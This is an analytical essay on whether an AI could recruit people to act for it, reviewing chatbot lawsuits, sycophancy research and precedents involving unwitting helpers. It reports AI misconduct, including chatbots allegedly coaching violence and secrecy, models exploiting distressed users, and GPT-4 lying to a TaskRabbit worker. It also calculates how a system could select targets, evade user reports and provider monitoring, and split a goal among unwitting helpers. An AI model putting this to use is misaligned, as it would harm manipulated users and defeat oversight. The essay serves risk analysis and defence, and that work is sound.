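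According to the lawsuit, Jonathan Gavalas came to believe that Gemini was conscious, was his wife, and was being held in a warehouse near Miami's airport. The suit alleges that Gemini guided him on a mission to stage a "catastrophic accident" near the airport and destroy all records and witnesses. In late September 2025, the suit says, he went there in tactical gear, armed with knives, to look for a humanoid robot and intercept a truck. The truck never appeared. He killed himself a few days later. Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* adds that the conversations had gone on for two months.

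Google says that Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI, repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline and is designed not to encourage violence or self-harm. Google's account and the family's could both be true, because a chatbot can give a warning in one message and return to the story in the next.

If the allegations are true, a widely used chatbot got a man to arm himself and travel to a real place to attack a vehicle, a far stronger effect than any experiment has shown. But the mission couldn't have achieved anything for Gemini, because Gemini was not in the warehouse. The alleged instructions read more like a thriller that the chatbot kept writing and the man believed than like a plan to benefit Gemini.

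O'Brien also describes a suit against OpenAI and Microsoft by the heirs of Suzanne Adams, who was 83 when her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her in 2025. The suit alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her. NDTV's *13-Year-Old Used School Laptop To Plan Suicide With Google Gemini, Lawsuit Claims* reports a November 2026 case in which the parents of a 13-year-old girl allege that Gemini reinforced her fears about her mental health and coached her to hide her distress from them. Her parents found out in time to intervene. Google is reviewing the allegation. If it proves true, it matters because no one in the persuasion experiments was asked to keep a secret.

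A lawsuit presents one side's selection from what may be thousands of messages, and lawyers take on the worst cases. These suits therefore provide little evidence of how often chatbots strongly affect users, but they could establish that it happens if courts accept the alleged facts.

### Attachment to GPT-4o

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a companion, and the company restored the old model for paying subscribers within days. Users had acted together to keep an AI model running, which an AI with an interest in its own survival might want.

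In the logs collected by Moore and colleagues, participants often feared that the company would erase "their" chatbot, and they devised rituals and coded messages to carry its memory and personality from one conversation to the next. One user asked the chatbot to write a message that would preserve its personality despite the company's safeguards. The chatbot wrote one, and the user pasted it into multiple conversations. Sharma and colleagues found Claude users building similar systems, so the habit is not limited to GPT-4o users.

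Users could have campaigned to keep GPT-4o even if the model had no desire to survive, just as people campaign to save television series and discontinued soft drinks. To show that GPT-4o recruited its defenders, researchers would need evidence that it urged users to protest without being asked. The campaign is also not a weakest-link case, since a company can ignore one unhappy customer but not thousands. It shows that a model can gain committed supporters just by being pleasant to talk to. A later model that did have plans might already have such supporters when it began to act on them.

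### Truth Terminal's $50,000

Truth Terminal, an AI persona, got money from someone who was neither ill nor deceived. Andy Ayrey, an AI enthusiast from New Zealand, created it by training an open model on about 500 bizarre conversations between two copies of Claude, along with a paper about religions invented by AI. It began posting on X (formerly Twitter) in June 2024. Its stated goals were making fart jokes, writing poetry and thinking about a mock religion based on an obscene internet meme.

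That July, Ayrey published Truth Terminal's ideas for spending $5 million. Marc Andreessen, a wealthy technology investor, saw them and discussed its plans with it in public. He then gave it $50,000 in bitcoin, knowing it was an AI. The money went to a wallet belonging to Ayrey. In October another X user linked Truth Terminal to a new cryptocurrency named after the religion. Ayrey asked Truth Terminal whether it endorsed the coin, and it said yes. Enthusiasm for the coin soared, and its total market value later passed $1 billion.

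In one respect, the Truth Terminal case fits the weakest-link argument better than the delusion cases do. The persona described what it would do with money, and one wealthy reader among many was enough to fund it. But Andreessen seems to have paid out of curiosity and amusement, and $50,000 is a small sum for him. He might have been much less generous if the persona had asked for something dangerous or asked in secret. A human also held the money and could have refused to spend it. Truth Terminal's success is evidence that an AI can attract resources by being entertaining, which is persuasion but not manipulation.

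### Whether a system could choose the direction

The weakest-link argument depends on there being people who can be strongly influenced, and the cases above include some. Users have given up relationships and homes over beliefs that a chatbot confirmed. Even if most of them were already becoming ill and the chatbot only made things worse, it is no longer reasonable to think that everyone treats a chatbot's words as mere text on a screen. Very probably, some users could be persuaded to take at least some actions that require a large sacrifice. A billion users would then include many such people.

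But the argument also requires the system to choose what it leads users towards, and the evidence for that is poor. In the Claude conversations, users mostly supplied the belief and Claude agreed with it. Among the 19 people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied, nine developed pseudoscientific theories such as faster-than-light travel, four thought they had supernatural powers and three felt that someone was watching them. A system steering its users towards one goal would presumably produce less variety. The main exception is that nine logs included discussions of AI sentience, and an AI could benefit if users believed in it. Chatbots encouraged this belief, but long conversations with a machine that speaks fluently about feelings could produce it without any plan.

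The persuasion experiments have the opposite weakness. In many of them, researchers randomly assigned which side the AI would argue, so they know it can push people in a chosen direction, but only on small matters. Nobody has shown a chatbot moving people very far towards an end chosen in advance.

A system that could only amplify beliefs might still be dangerous, however. With a billion users, it could wait for someone who already had a grievance against a particular company and then agree with them, rather than having to instil one in a contented person. It would need to recognise the right person and have a reason to encourage them, and none of these cases shows a chatbot doing that.

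It would also need someone who could complete the task. A person in crisis who completes each step of a plan 80% of the time would complete all of a ten-step plan only 11% of the time. A one-step errand would still succeed 80% of the time. A delusional person may also add steps or decide that the chatbot is part of the conspiracy. Two of the 19 participants felt that they had to share their discoveries with authorities such as the media, security agencies or scientific institutions, which would ruin any plan that depended on secrecy. In other cases, a doctor, relative or police officer might read the chat log.

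## What it would take to find persuadable users, and who would notice

To get help from one of its users, an AI would have to pick the right person out of about a billion. Ordinary training can unintentionally teach a model to treat some users differently. Deliberately searching for a rare kind of person is harder, because almost everyone the system approached would refuse and a few might report it.

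### Training that singles out exploitable users

Companies train chatbots partly on users' ratings, so replies that earn a thumbs-up become more common. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when some users give a thumbs-up to replies that harm them. They put Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training, in conversations with simulated users. In one setting, the model played a therapy chatbot and the users described temptations such as gambling, theft or drugs.

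Another copy of Llama played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model towards the first group and away from the second, then repeated the process with the new version. When every user rewarded the model for encouraging their bad habit, it began to do so within a few rounds. One simulated pharmacist was thinking of selling medicine from work to buy lottery tickets, and the model told him the plan was clever.

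The researchers then made only some of the users exploitable. The model received notes describing these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving nearly everyone else proper advice.

The researchers also tried other cues, in case the notes had made exploitable users too easy to identify. Half of the users in these tests were exploitable. In one version, the only difference in the notes was that exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned this pattern even faster. In another, the model had no notes and both kinds of user began with identical messages, so it could tell them apart only by how they continued the conversation. It did this less well, but still behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable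 users, compared with 20% of those with others.

None of this requires a model to have a plan. If some users approve of flattery and others of honesty, training will favour a model that can tell them apart. But that model has learned only whom to flatter, and someone who enjoys hearing that their gambling is sensible may have no interest in running errands for an AI. Training also needs examples, which are scarce for rare traits. If 2% of users are exploitable, one conversation in 50 is with such a user, whereas a trait found in one person in a million would turn up about once in a million conversations.

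The simulated users are the main weakness. The researchers decided in advance that some users would reward harmful replies, and another language model predicted how those users would rate each one. They say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it does. Their results still suggest that developers could easily miss this behaviour. The model trained with 2% exploitable users scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, because those tests contained few of the cues that set off the harmful replies.

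### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A commercial chatbot soon showed part of this problem. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 24, 2025, after adding a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI believes the new reward and several other changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

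OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and released the update on the strength of the users' feedback. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that people then complained that the model was obsequious. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

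So user approval can make a widely used model worse, even when its developer tests it first. But the episode isn't evidence of targeting, because GPT-4o flattered people in general. That is also why so many noticed. If it had flattered only 2% of users, at most a fiftieth as many people would have had reason to complain, and average ratings would hardly have changed.

OpenAI said afterwards that it would test for sycophancy before each launch and treat it as a reason to block one. Later evidence on how training affects this is mixed. Sharma and colleagues used Claude to generate 360 prompts likely to draw disempowering replies, such as requests to be told what to do. They collected 32 replies to each prompt and used a preference model, which predicts which reply people would prefer, to choose among them. Developers use such predictions as a reward in training. Choosing replies this way did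 not change the share of disempowering ones much.

### What current models do with a user's troubles

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models exploit a weakness that a customer mentions. They had 15 models act as a company's chat assistant in 540 everyday situations. In one, an airline customer chooses between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. They first recorded which option each model recommended when it had no goal, then secretly instructed it to promote the other one. Some customers said that they were anxious or that money was extremely tight, while otherwise identical customers said the opposite.

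Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the option they had been told to, and 12 used the customer's distress or money troubles as a reason to take it. Across the nine open models, mentioning distress raised the rate of such exploitation by 6.7 percentage points compared with saying the opposite, and mentioning money trouble raised it by 10.4 points. The newest Gemini model tested showed increases of about 20 points for each. But customers who had nobody to talk to fared no worse than those who did, and customers who said they didn't understand the subject fared slightly better than those who said they did.

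Two OpenAI models behaved quite differently. GPT-6.1-sol promoted the company's option in at most about 2% of its replies. GPT-5.4-mini promoted it in 31% when openly told to, but was less likely to exploit customers who were short of money than other customers. When one customer who was short of money asked about paying to choose a seat, the model advised against it, even though it had been told to sell seat selection. Developers can evidently train much of this behaviour out.

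Models also respond to emotion even when they aren't instructed to sell something. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) reports that models become more sycophantic when a user's message has emotional content.

In the customer service experiment, a business supplied the goal and the customer had already started the conversation, so the models did not have to find anyone. The experiment measured only what the models wrote, so the results don't show that anxious or poor customers were easier to persuade. Personalization has had only small effects on persuasion, including in a test of political messages by Argyle et al. (2025). But personal information that does little to improve an argument could still help a system decide whom to approach.

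### Looking for one person in a million

Scammers have long had to search for rare people, and Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, explains how this shapes their emails. Of the scam emails collected on one website, 51% mention Nigeria and another 34% mention a different West African country, although most people now recognise the story at once and a scammer could easily claim to be from Switzerland. Sending an email costs almost nothing, but corresponding with everyone who replies takes a lot of work, and most people who answered a plausible email would realise the truth before paying. An absurd email deters them from replying at all. The few who do reply are the most gullible, so the scammer wastes less time.

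Herley turns this into a general model. Suppose that a share *d* of people would pay if the scammer pursued them. Each of them brings a gain *G*, and each failed attempt costs *C*. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if *dG* is greater than (1 − *d*)*C*, which means:

*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*)

If 1% of people would pay, pursuing everyone is profitable only if a success brings in more than 99 times what a failure costs. When potential victims are too rare for that, the scammer has to guess who they are and pursue only the most likely ones.

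As potential victims become rarer, the number of people a scammer defrauds falls even faster. In one of Herley's examples, the scammer gives everyone a score, and a random potential victim scores higher than a random other person 90% of the time. A successful attempt earns nine times what a failed one costs. If one person in ten is a potential victim, the scammer makes the most profit by pursuing 82% of the potential victims. If only one in 100 is, that share drops to 34%. A tenfold drop in potential victims therefore cuts the number who lose money by a factor of 24.

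The remaining two thirds escape because they are too hard to distinguish from everyone else. Herley therefore disputes that someone attacking a crowd faces a weakest-link defence. Every person who would waste the attacker's time makes the search less worthwhile, which helps protect the most vulnerable people in the crowd.

An AI looking for a helper would not need to make a profit. One helper might be enough, even if the AI missed nearly all the other persuadable users. Conversation also takes it very little effort. Herley assumes that internet scammers have almost no chance of getting caught, but a chatbot runs on the computers of a company that can change it or switch it off, so the main risk to the AI is that someone reports it.

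Suppose one user in a million would comply with a serious request, and each approach has a 0.1% chance of leading to a report. A system that chose people at random would need about a million approaches to find one who complied, which would lead to about 1,000 reports. If conversational cues let it pick a group in which one person in 1,000 would comply, it would need about 1,000 approaches, which would lead to one report on average. The chance of no report in 1,000 approaches is 0.999^1,000, or about 37%.

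A system that stopped at its first success might need more or fewer approaches than this. If each approach succeeds with probability *p* and leads to a report with probability *r*, the chance that a success comes before any report is *p*/(*p* + *r*). With *r* at 0.1%, this gives:

| Share of those approached who would comply | Expected approaches for one success | Expected reports | Chance of a success before any report |
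| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in a million | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 0.1 | 91% |

The number of users doesn't appear in the formula. A larger public is more likely to include a persuadable person, but a blind search for that person is no less likely to be noticed.

Raising the share of people who comply from one in a million to one in 1,000 would take very good cues about who is persuadable. When Williams and colleagues gave exploitable users and other users the same opening message, the model was 3.75 times as likely to behave harmfully with the exploitable ones. A system that selected people this well would raise the share who comply to only about four in a million.

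Herley's model gives an idea of how accurate a system's scores would have to be to be enough for finding persuadable users. Suppose that about 1,000 of a billion users are persuadable, that scores follow a normal curve in both groups, and that a random persuadable user scores higher than a random other user 95% of the time. If the system approached only the 68,000 or so highest-scoring users, about 68 of them would comply, or one in 1,000. It would miss the other 930 or so persuadable users, but that wouldn't matter if it needed only one. With a billion users, the system could be extremely selective and still have candidates left. In a population of a million, the same method would approach about 68 people and would probably find nobody.

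Learning to score people so accurately is difficult. Herley calls this a Catch-22 because an attacker needs many examples of rare victims to learn to recognise them, but must already be able to recognise them to collect the examples. A system searching blindly for just 100 examples of a one-in-a-million trait would need to make about 100 million approaches, which would draw 100,000 reports.

A system might get around this by learning from requests that people often agree to, such as suggestions about what to buy. That would help only if the people who readily take shopping advice were also the ones who would do something serious. Persuadable users may also respond to different approaches. Splitting the potential victims in Herley's example into 20 types, each needing its own approach, would cut the share worth pursuing from 34% to 2%.

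### Suspicious users

A public large enough to include the most persuadable people also includes the most suspicious. In Hirshleifer's terms, persuasion may be a weakest-link problem, but detecting it is a best-shot problem, because one person who recognises the manipulation and tells the right people could protect everyone. With an oracle that had ten operators, only those ten people might notice and report it.

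The GPT-4o episode supports this argument, because users' complaints helped expose within days a problem that OpenAI's tests had missed. People can also detect clumsy manipulation unaided. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, built a chatbot that secretly pushed people towards harmful choices, and tried an early version on 12 volunteers. The volunteers often noticed the manipulation, and one had "the feeling that it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". The researchers therefore made the chatbot subtler for the main study.

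In the main study, which had 488 participants, some saw labels that pointed out the chatbot's manipulative tactics and hidden aims. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's goal than those of participants who saw no labels. So people can resist manipulation much better once they know about it, but they need someone to point it out.

Suspicion protects users less when the manipulation is mild. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who reasons perfectly from the evidence and talks to a chatbot that tends to agree with them. Users who suspect the chatbot of sycophancy drift into false beliefs much less often than trusting users, but some still do. They quickly see through an extremely sycophantic chatbot but are more vulnerable to one about as sycophantic as they expected.

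Experiments with real people also show that manipulation can go unnoticed. Jiang and colleagues cite work by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advisers with a hidden objective raised the odds of choosing the worse option five- to eightfold, yet participants still rated them as helpful. In 2025, researchers posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI’s quiet power to persuade* (Gülen, 2025) reports that these comments changed more minds than human ones did, and that users didn't know an AI had written them. Those comments were public, on a forum that attracts people who enjoy finding fault with an argument, while a private chat has no such audience.

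People who notice manipulation may not report it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who spotted sycophancy and then used the chatbot only for practical tasks. The people most affected also have the least reason to complain. Sharma and colleagues found that users who had apparently adopted a false belief from Claude gave those conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, while users who regretted acting on its advice did so less often.

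Susceptible users may also select themselves, as they do when they answer a scammer's email. A chatbot that says it is conscious and in love will strike many people as ridiculous, and they will leave or change the subject. Those who stay and ask for more have shown they are unusually receptive, even if the chatbot said it for no reason. This self-selection could reduce reports as well as increase compliance. If one in 1,000 of those who stayed would comply and only one in 10,000 would report it, the chance that someone complies before anyone reports it would rise from 50% to 91%.

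An outlandish message is riskier for a chatbot than for a scammer, though. Scammers don't mind if a million people laugh at their email and delete it. If a chatbot made strange claims to a million users, they would post thousands of examples online, and its developer would want to know why.

A provider might reasonably wait for a pattern before acting, because a single complaint about an odd conversation looks much like a joke or a misunderstanding. Suppose it acted only after ten similar reports. If the people approached were as likely to comply as to report, the chance of at least one success before the tenth report would be 1 − (1/2)^10, or 99.9%. In a blind search for one person in a million, the chance would still be only about 1%. User reports therefore work well against a system that approaches people indiscriminately but poorly against one that already knows whom to approach.

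### What a provider could see

A provider can examine and compare the conversations on its own computers without waiting for complaints. A request that seems odd to each of 1,000 users would look very suspicious to someone who saw all the conversations together.

Suppose a provider reviewed a random 1% of conversations and recognised half of the manipulative ones it saw. Each approach would then have a 0.5% chance of discovery, five times the reporting rate assumed earlier. The chance that all of 1,000 approaches would go undetected would be less than 1%. Armstrong's proposal to check a random sample of an oracle's answers relied on similar reasoning.

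Recognising half may be optimistic. When two of Smith's team independently labelled the tactics in 100 of their chatbot's replies, they agreed only moderately, scoring between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model's labels agreed with theirs even less, scoring no more than 0.11. The labels in the main study came from the chatbot's own record of what it was trying to do. Such a record would be hard to rely on if a system had aims its developers did not know about.

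Jiang and colleagues got better results by training small models for the job. The best model distinguished exploitative sales talk from ordinary sales talk with 83% accuracy when it could read both the customer's message and the reply. General-purpose language models reached at most 62%, where guessing would score 50%. The trained detectors missed more cases when the customer really was distressed or short of money, perhaps because sympathetic and exploitative replies use many of the same words. They were also worse at recognising exploitation of weaknesses absent from their training data.

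Even 83% accuracy is far too low for screening a whole public. If 1,000 of 100 million daily conversations were manipulative, a detector that was wrong about 17% of the time would catch about 830 of them and wrongly flag 17 million others. Like Herley's scammer, the provider would be looking for something rare among far more things that resemble it. But the provider can look for repetition, which the scammer can't.

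The checks that providers have disclosed fall well short of a search for one aim pursued across many users. OpenAI's published estimates cover signs of distress and attachment in users, and its review of the GPT-4o update describes monitoring early usage and feedback for two days after the release. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) extends tests that Google published with its Gemini 3 Pro model, using experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. These experiments show what a model can do to volunteers, but they don't measure what it is doing to users. They also complicate monitoring. Jiang and colleagues note that models that used manipulative tactics more often were not reliably better at manipulating people, so a monitor that counted tactics could overlook the most effective model.

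Anthropic's study of Claude conversations comes closest, because grouping similar conversations from different people could reveal a recurring request. But Sharma and colleagues list analysis across several conversations and real-time monitoring as future work. Providers may also do more monitoring than they publish, for good reasons. The study used Claude models as raters, which is sensible when the concern is sycophancy, but a reviewer other than Claude would be needed if the concern were that Claude had an aim of its own.

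As another defence, Herley suggests adding targets that look promising but lead nowhere. A provider could do this with test accounts that behave like persuadable users and report every approach. In the earlier example, 68,000 high-scoring users included 68 who would comply and about 68 who would report. Adding 680 test accounts would cut the chance of a success before the first report from 50% to 8%, if the system could not tell them from real people.

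## The argument that a goal can be split among unwitting helpers

A system that asks each person only for something ordinary doesn't need to find a rare kind of user, and the people it asks have little to report. The distributed-recruitment argument builds on this and has five premises:

1. The goal divides into parts.
2. Each part looks harmless to the person who does it.
3. Ordinary people will do the parts for pay, out of kindness or from curiosity.
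4. Someone, perhaps the system itself, can put the results together.
5. Nobody connects the pieces in time to stop the plan.

Yudkowsky's scenario needed only one unwitting helper, but this argument imagines dozens.

Splitting a goal among unwitting helpers takes very little persuasion, because many people would do an ordinary paid errand anyway. If one person in ten would photograph a shop front for $25, a system could fill 20 such jobs by asking about 200 people, even if nothing it wrote changed anyone's mind. The finding that eight weeks of covert argument barely moved political opinions therefore offers little reassurance about this risk.

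The hard part is organising the work. The system has to divide the goal into tasks, find people to do them, notice when something has gone wrong and combine the results, without telling the helpers what the work is for.

### Wartime work at Oak Ridge

The largest precedent is the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, about 10,000 young women operated the machines that separated uranium for the bomb, and administrators gave them no hint of the machines' purpose, according to the National Park Service's *The Calutron Girls*. One woman sat on a stool for eight hours a shift, adjusting knobs to keep a needle near the centre of its range. She recalls in the National Archives' *The Calutron Girls* that she knew only that the work would help win the war. The women learned what the machines were for on August 6, 1945, when the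 bomb fell on Hiroshima.

Even without knowing the purpose, they ran the machines more efficiently than scientists did. This was partly because they called a supervisor when there was a problem, while a scientist would have tried to fix it. But this worked only because the supervisor could get help from people who understood the machines.

It is also unclear whether many of the women would have refused if they had known. One said afterwards that she disliked her part in so many deaths, but that somebody had to do it. The administrators kept the women ignorant to protect a secret, whereas the distributed-recruitment argument mostly concerns goals that people would refuse to serve knowingly.

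The secrecy was imperfect. Investigators handled more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached people who weren't supposed to have it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). Most of the leaks seem to have been accidental. In 1943 several clergymen in the South preached about the devastating energy in tiny quantities of uranium 235, and investigators traced the sermons to a Bible college's pamphlet, which turned out to be harmless.

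The project survived its leaks, so a plan can go ahead even after many people have let something slip. But the project had advantages that an AI with a secret aim would lack. Its official history attributes people's willingness to keep quiet more to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers than to fear of punishment. Workers who asked too many questions sometimes vanished from their jobs. And the government investigated leaks to protect the project, whereas it would presumably try to stop the AI.

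### Crowd workers

Many people now do small jobs over the internet for employers they never meet. In 2008, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for such jobs, could earn between one cent and $10 for a task such as marking the pavement in a photograph of a bus stop. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain (2008), in *Ubiquitous Human Computing*, warned that these workers get no sense of the larger enterprise and so can't judge whether it is moral. This means they can't refuse to contribute to it on moral grounds, as someone might refuse a career at a tobacco company.

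Zittrain's best example involves captchas, the distorted letters that websites ask users to type to prove they are human. Spammers wanted to post on such websites, so they copied the captchas onto their own sites and offered free pornography to visitors who solved one. The spammers' software then sent each answer back to the original website. The spammers paid the visitors no money and did not have to persuade them of anything.

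Captchas are unusually easy to divide up, though. Every part is the same, takes a few seconds and is useful on its own, so nothing has to be assembled. Zittrain's other warnings concern harder projects. In a talk described in Santa Clara University's *Ubiquitous Human Computing and the Future of the Internet*, he worried that people who solve scientific problems for prizes might be contributing to something harmful. Big Think's *Is Your Mind for Sale?* adds the possibility of a government using crowd workers to identify dissidents. No one has documented a case of either.

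### Money mules

Money mules are people who pass on stolen money for criminals, usually through their own bank accounts. *Money Mules*, a notice from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), distinguishes three types. Unwitting mules believe they are helping an employer or a romantic partner, witting mules ignore the warning signs, and complicit mules know what they are doing. Another IC3 notice, also called *Money Mules*, describes unwitting mules who keep part of the money as a gift or payment.

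Money mules who take part knowingly generally started out unwitting, and some keep opening accounts after bank staff have warned them. So a helper who becomes suspicious may not raise an alarm. Someone who is earning money or believes they are in love has good reason not to ask questions, and someone who has already helped may fear getting into trouble. The Atlanta Fed's *Slowing Down the Mule Train* (2020) describes criminals moving money through the account of a person who finds out only on checking it. Helpers can fall anywhere between that person and a willing accomplice, depending on how much they avoid finding out.

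Mules are also fairly easy to trace, because the accounts are in their names. The Justice Department's *U.S. Law Enforcement Takes Action Against More Than 3,000 Money Mules* describes a single annual campaign. But catching a mule doesn't necessarily lead investigators to whoever sent the instructions, and the same would be true of catching a helper who knew only an online account that might belong to a person or an AI.

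### The attack on Kim Jong-nam

On February 13, 2017, two women smeared the nerve agent VX on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, at Kuala Lumpur airport. He died soon afterwards. The women, Siti Aisyah from Indonesia and Doan Thi Huong from Vietnam, said they thought they were playing a prank for a video show, and that men had paid them to play similar pranks before. Malaysia's police chief said at the time that they had known the substance was toxic. Prosecutors dropped the murder charge against Aisyah in March 2019. Huong pleaded guilty to a lesser charge and was released that May, so no court finally decided whether the women had known.

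If the women's account is true, even the last and most harmful step of a plan can look harmless to the person who takes it. The earlier pranks would have made the last one seem normal, and the pay was apparently modest. But someone had to train the women and bring them to the right place at the right time, and the North Korean men whom police suspected of organising the attack were at the airport that day.

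English law calls an unwitting helper an innocent agent and holds the person who used them responsible. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes an old English case in which Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple and she, not knowing it was poisoned, handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but not his wife. Krook points out that if an AI organises the crime by itself, there is no person in Saunders's position for the law to hold responsible.

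These cases are good evidence that people will do parts of a plan they don't understand. They are much weaker evidence that an AI could run the whole plan, because in each case people who knew the goal chose the tasks and dealt with whatever went wrong.

### AI systems that hire people

An AI system first got a hired worker to help it in a test of GPT-4, before OpenAI released the model in March 2023. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had the model ask a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a captcha. The worker asked, half jokingly, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker gave it the answer. The researchers had pointed the model towards TaskRabbit and operated the website for it, so the test showed that the model would deceive a helper, but not that it could find and manage one unaided.

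An AI agent can now do much more of this itself. RentAHuman, a marketplace launched in February 2026, lets agents post jobs directly through a software connection and holds the payment until the requester approves the work. It advertises more than 787,000 profiles in over 100 countries, though a profile only means that someone has signed up. Y Combinator, a start-up investor, lists the company with a staff of three. RentAHuman also runs its own experiments, such as a laundromat managed by AI.

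One job on the site comes very close to the third premise. It offered €9 to anyone who would walk slowly in circles in front of Porto's city hall for ten minutes and record a video. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports that somebody did it, even though the listing gave no reason. In Budapest, an artist trying out the site paid someone $70 to stand in a square for two hours with a sign saying that an AI had hired them. The site's founder told Pérez Colomé that most listings come from people who run or use agents.

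Two studies offer evidence about who posts jobs on the site. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers the 303 listings that were public on February 20. Software submitted 99 of them, about a third. AI agents didn't necessarily write all 99, since a person can also submit a listing through software, but some accounts posted a new job about every 30 seconds. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) covers 779 listings from the end of May. Only 72 of them, about 9%, had a label naming an agent or bot as the requester, and these came from 20 displayed names.

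But the labels are unreliable. In February almost every listing was labeled "human", including all 99 that software had submitted, so someone looking for work couldn't tell from the label whether an AI was hiring. The share of jobs that agents post on their own initiative is unknown and may be tiny.

Requesters seem to fill few of these jobs. In February they had formally filled fewer than 3% of the 12,049 places on offer, although the median listing had 29 applications. By the end of May they had cancelled more than half of the listings that YeckehZaare studied. Two rival websites were almost empty. Some people may also have done work without being hired. One of the researchers applied to follow an Instagram page for money, followed it and sent proof, but was neither accepted nor paid.

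### Misuse of hiring websites

Mehta and Deshkumar found six kinds of abuse, including jobs that involved opening accounts in bulk, pretending to be someone else in job interviews and signing up for financial sites through referral links. They tested seven simple screening rules, such as looking for requests to open accounts. The rules flagged 52 of the 303 listings, and the researchers considered only one of those harmless. They had read the listings before writing the rules, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones.

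These rules would do little to prevent distributed recruitment, which relies on jobs that look harmless. The most relevant case in the study is an automated system that posted seven jobs asking workers to telephone a public library and send what they learned directly to its software. No worker could see what the answers were for, and no human needed to collect them. The system may well have had an innocent purpose, such as checking opening hours. Neither study reports a group of listings that served one concealed goal, although public listings would be unlikely to reveal one.

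In another job, an agent sought someone to bring a particular item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. The researchers describe this as an agent turning a request into a physical delivery with no apparent human review. Krook quotes what seems to be the same listing, in which the item is a cold Pepsi and the recipient is the agent's own user, who presumably knew about the job.

Personal agents such as Dots and Muse can recruit people without a marketplace. If an agent emailed one of the user's friends from the user's account to ask for a small favour, the friend would probably do it for the user's sake, without needing payment or a persuasive argument. Requiring the agent to ask the user's permission first would prevent this only if the user found the favour odd.

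### A plan with 20 tasks

Even if every helper is willing, a plan with many parts has many chances to fail. Consider a goal that needs 20 different tasks. Each helper succeeds 90% of the time, and each has a 1% chance of raising an alarm, meaning that they tell someone who could act on it. If the system gives each task to *k* helpers, a task fails only when all *k* of them fail, so the chance that every task gets done is:

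(1 − 0.1^*k*)^20

There are 20*k* helpers in total, and the risk that at least one raises an alarm is:

1 − 0.99^(20*k*)

| Helpers per task | Chance that all 20 tasks get done | Risk of at least one alarm | Chance that all get done with no alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 12% | 18% | 10% |
| 2 | 82% | 33% | 55% |
| 3 | 98% | 45% | 54% |
| 4 | almost 100% | 55% | 45% |

With one helper per task, the plan will probably fail unnoticed because some helper makes a mistake or doesn't turn up. A second helper for each task makes completion far more likely. Using more than two helpers per task adds more risk than benefit, and the chance of finishing without an alarm never rises much above half.

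A system that could check each result would do better. It could start with one helper per task and hire another only when the first failed, which would take about 22 helpers in all. Its chance of finishing without an alarm would be about 80%, if it had time to wait. Being able to check results would therefore help such a system more than having many spare helpers.

Larger plans are much riskier. With 100 tasks and three helpers for each, the chance of completion would still be 90%, but the risk of an alarm would be 95%.

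The 90% and 1% figures are illustrations, and nobody has measured either for tasks like these. If each helper had a 5% chance of raising an alarm, two helpers per task would bring the chance of at least one alarm to 87%.

### When failures and alarms are connected

All these figures assume independence, meaning that one helper's success or alarm has no effect on anyone else's and that a helper's own success and alarm are unrelated. Real plans would often break this assumption. Suppose helpers never make mistakes, but each task has a 10% chance of having the wrong instructions. Every helper still succeeds 90% of the time, but when a task's instructions are wrong, everyone assigned to it fails. Hiring more helpers then raises the risk of an alarm while the chance of completing the plan stays at 12%.

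Helpers' suspicions can also be connected. A news report about one strange errand would make other helpers reexamine theirs. Two people hired for the same task might meet, or see the same listing twice and wonder why.

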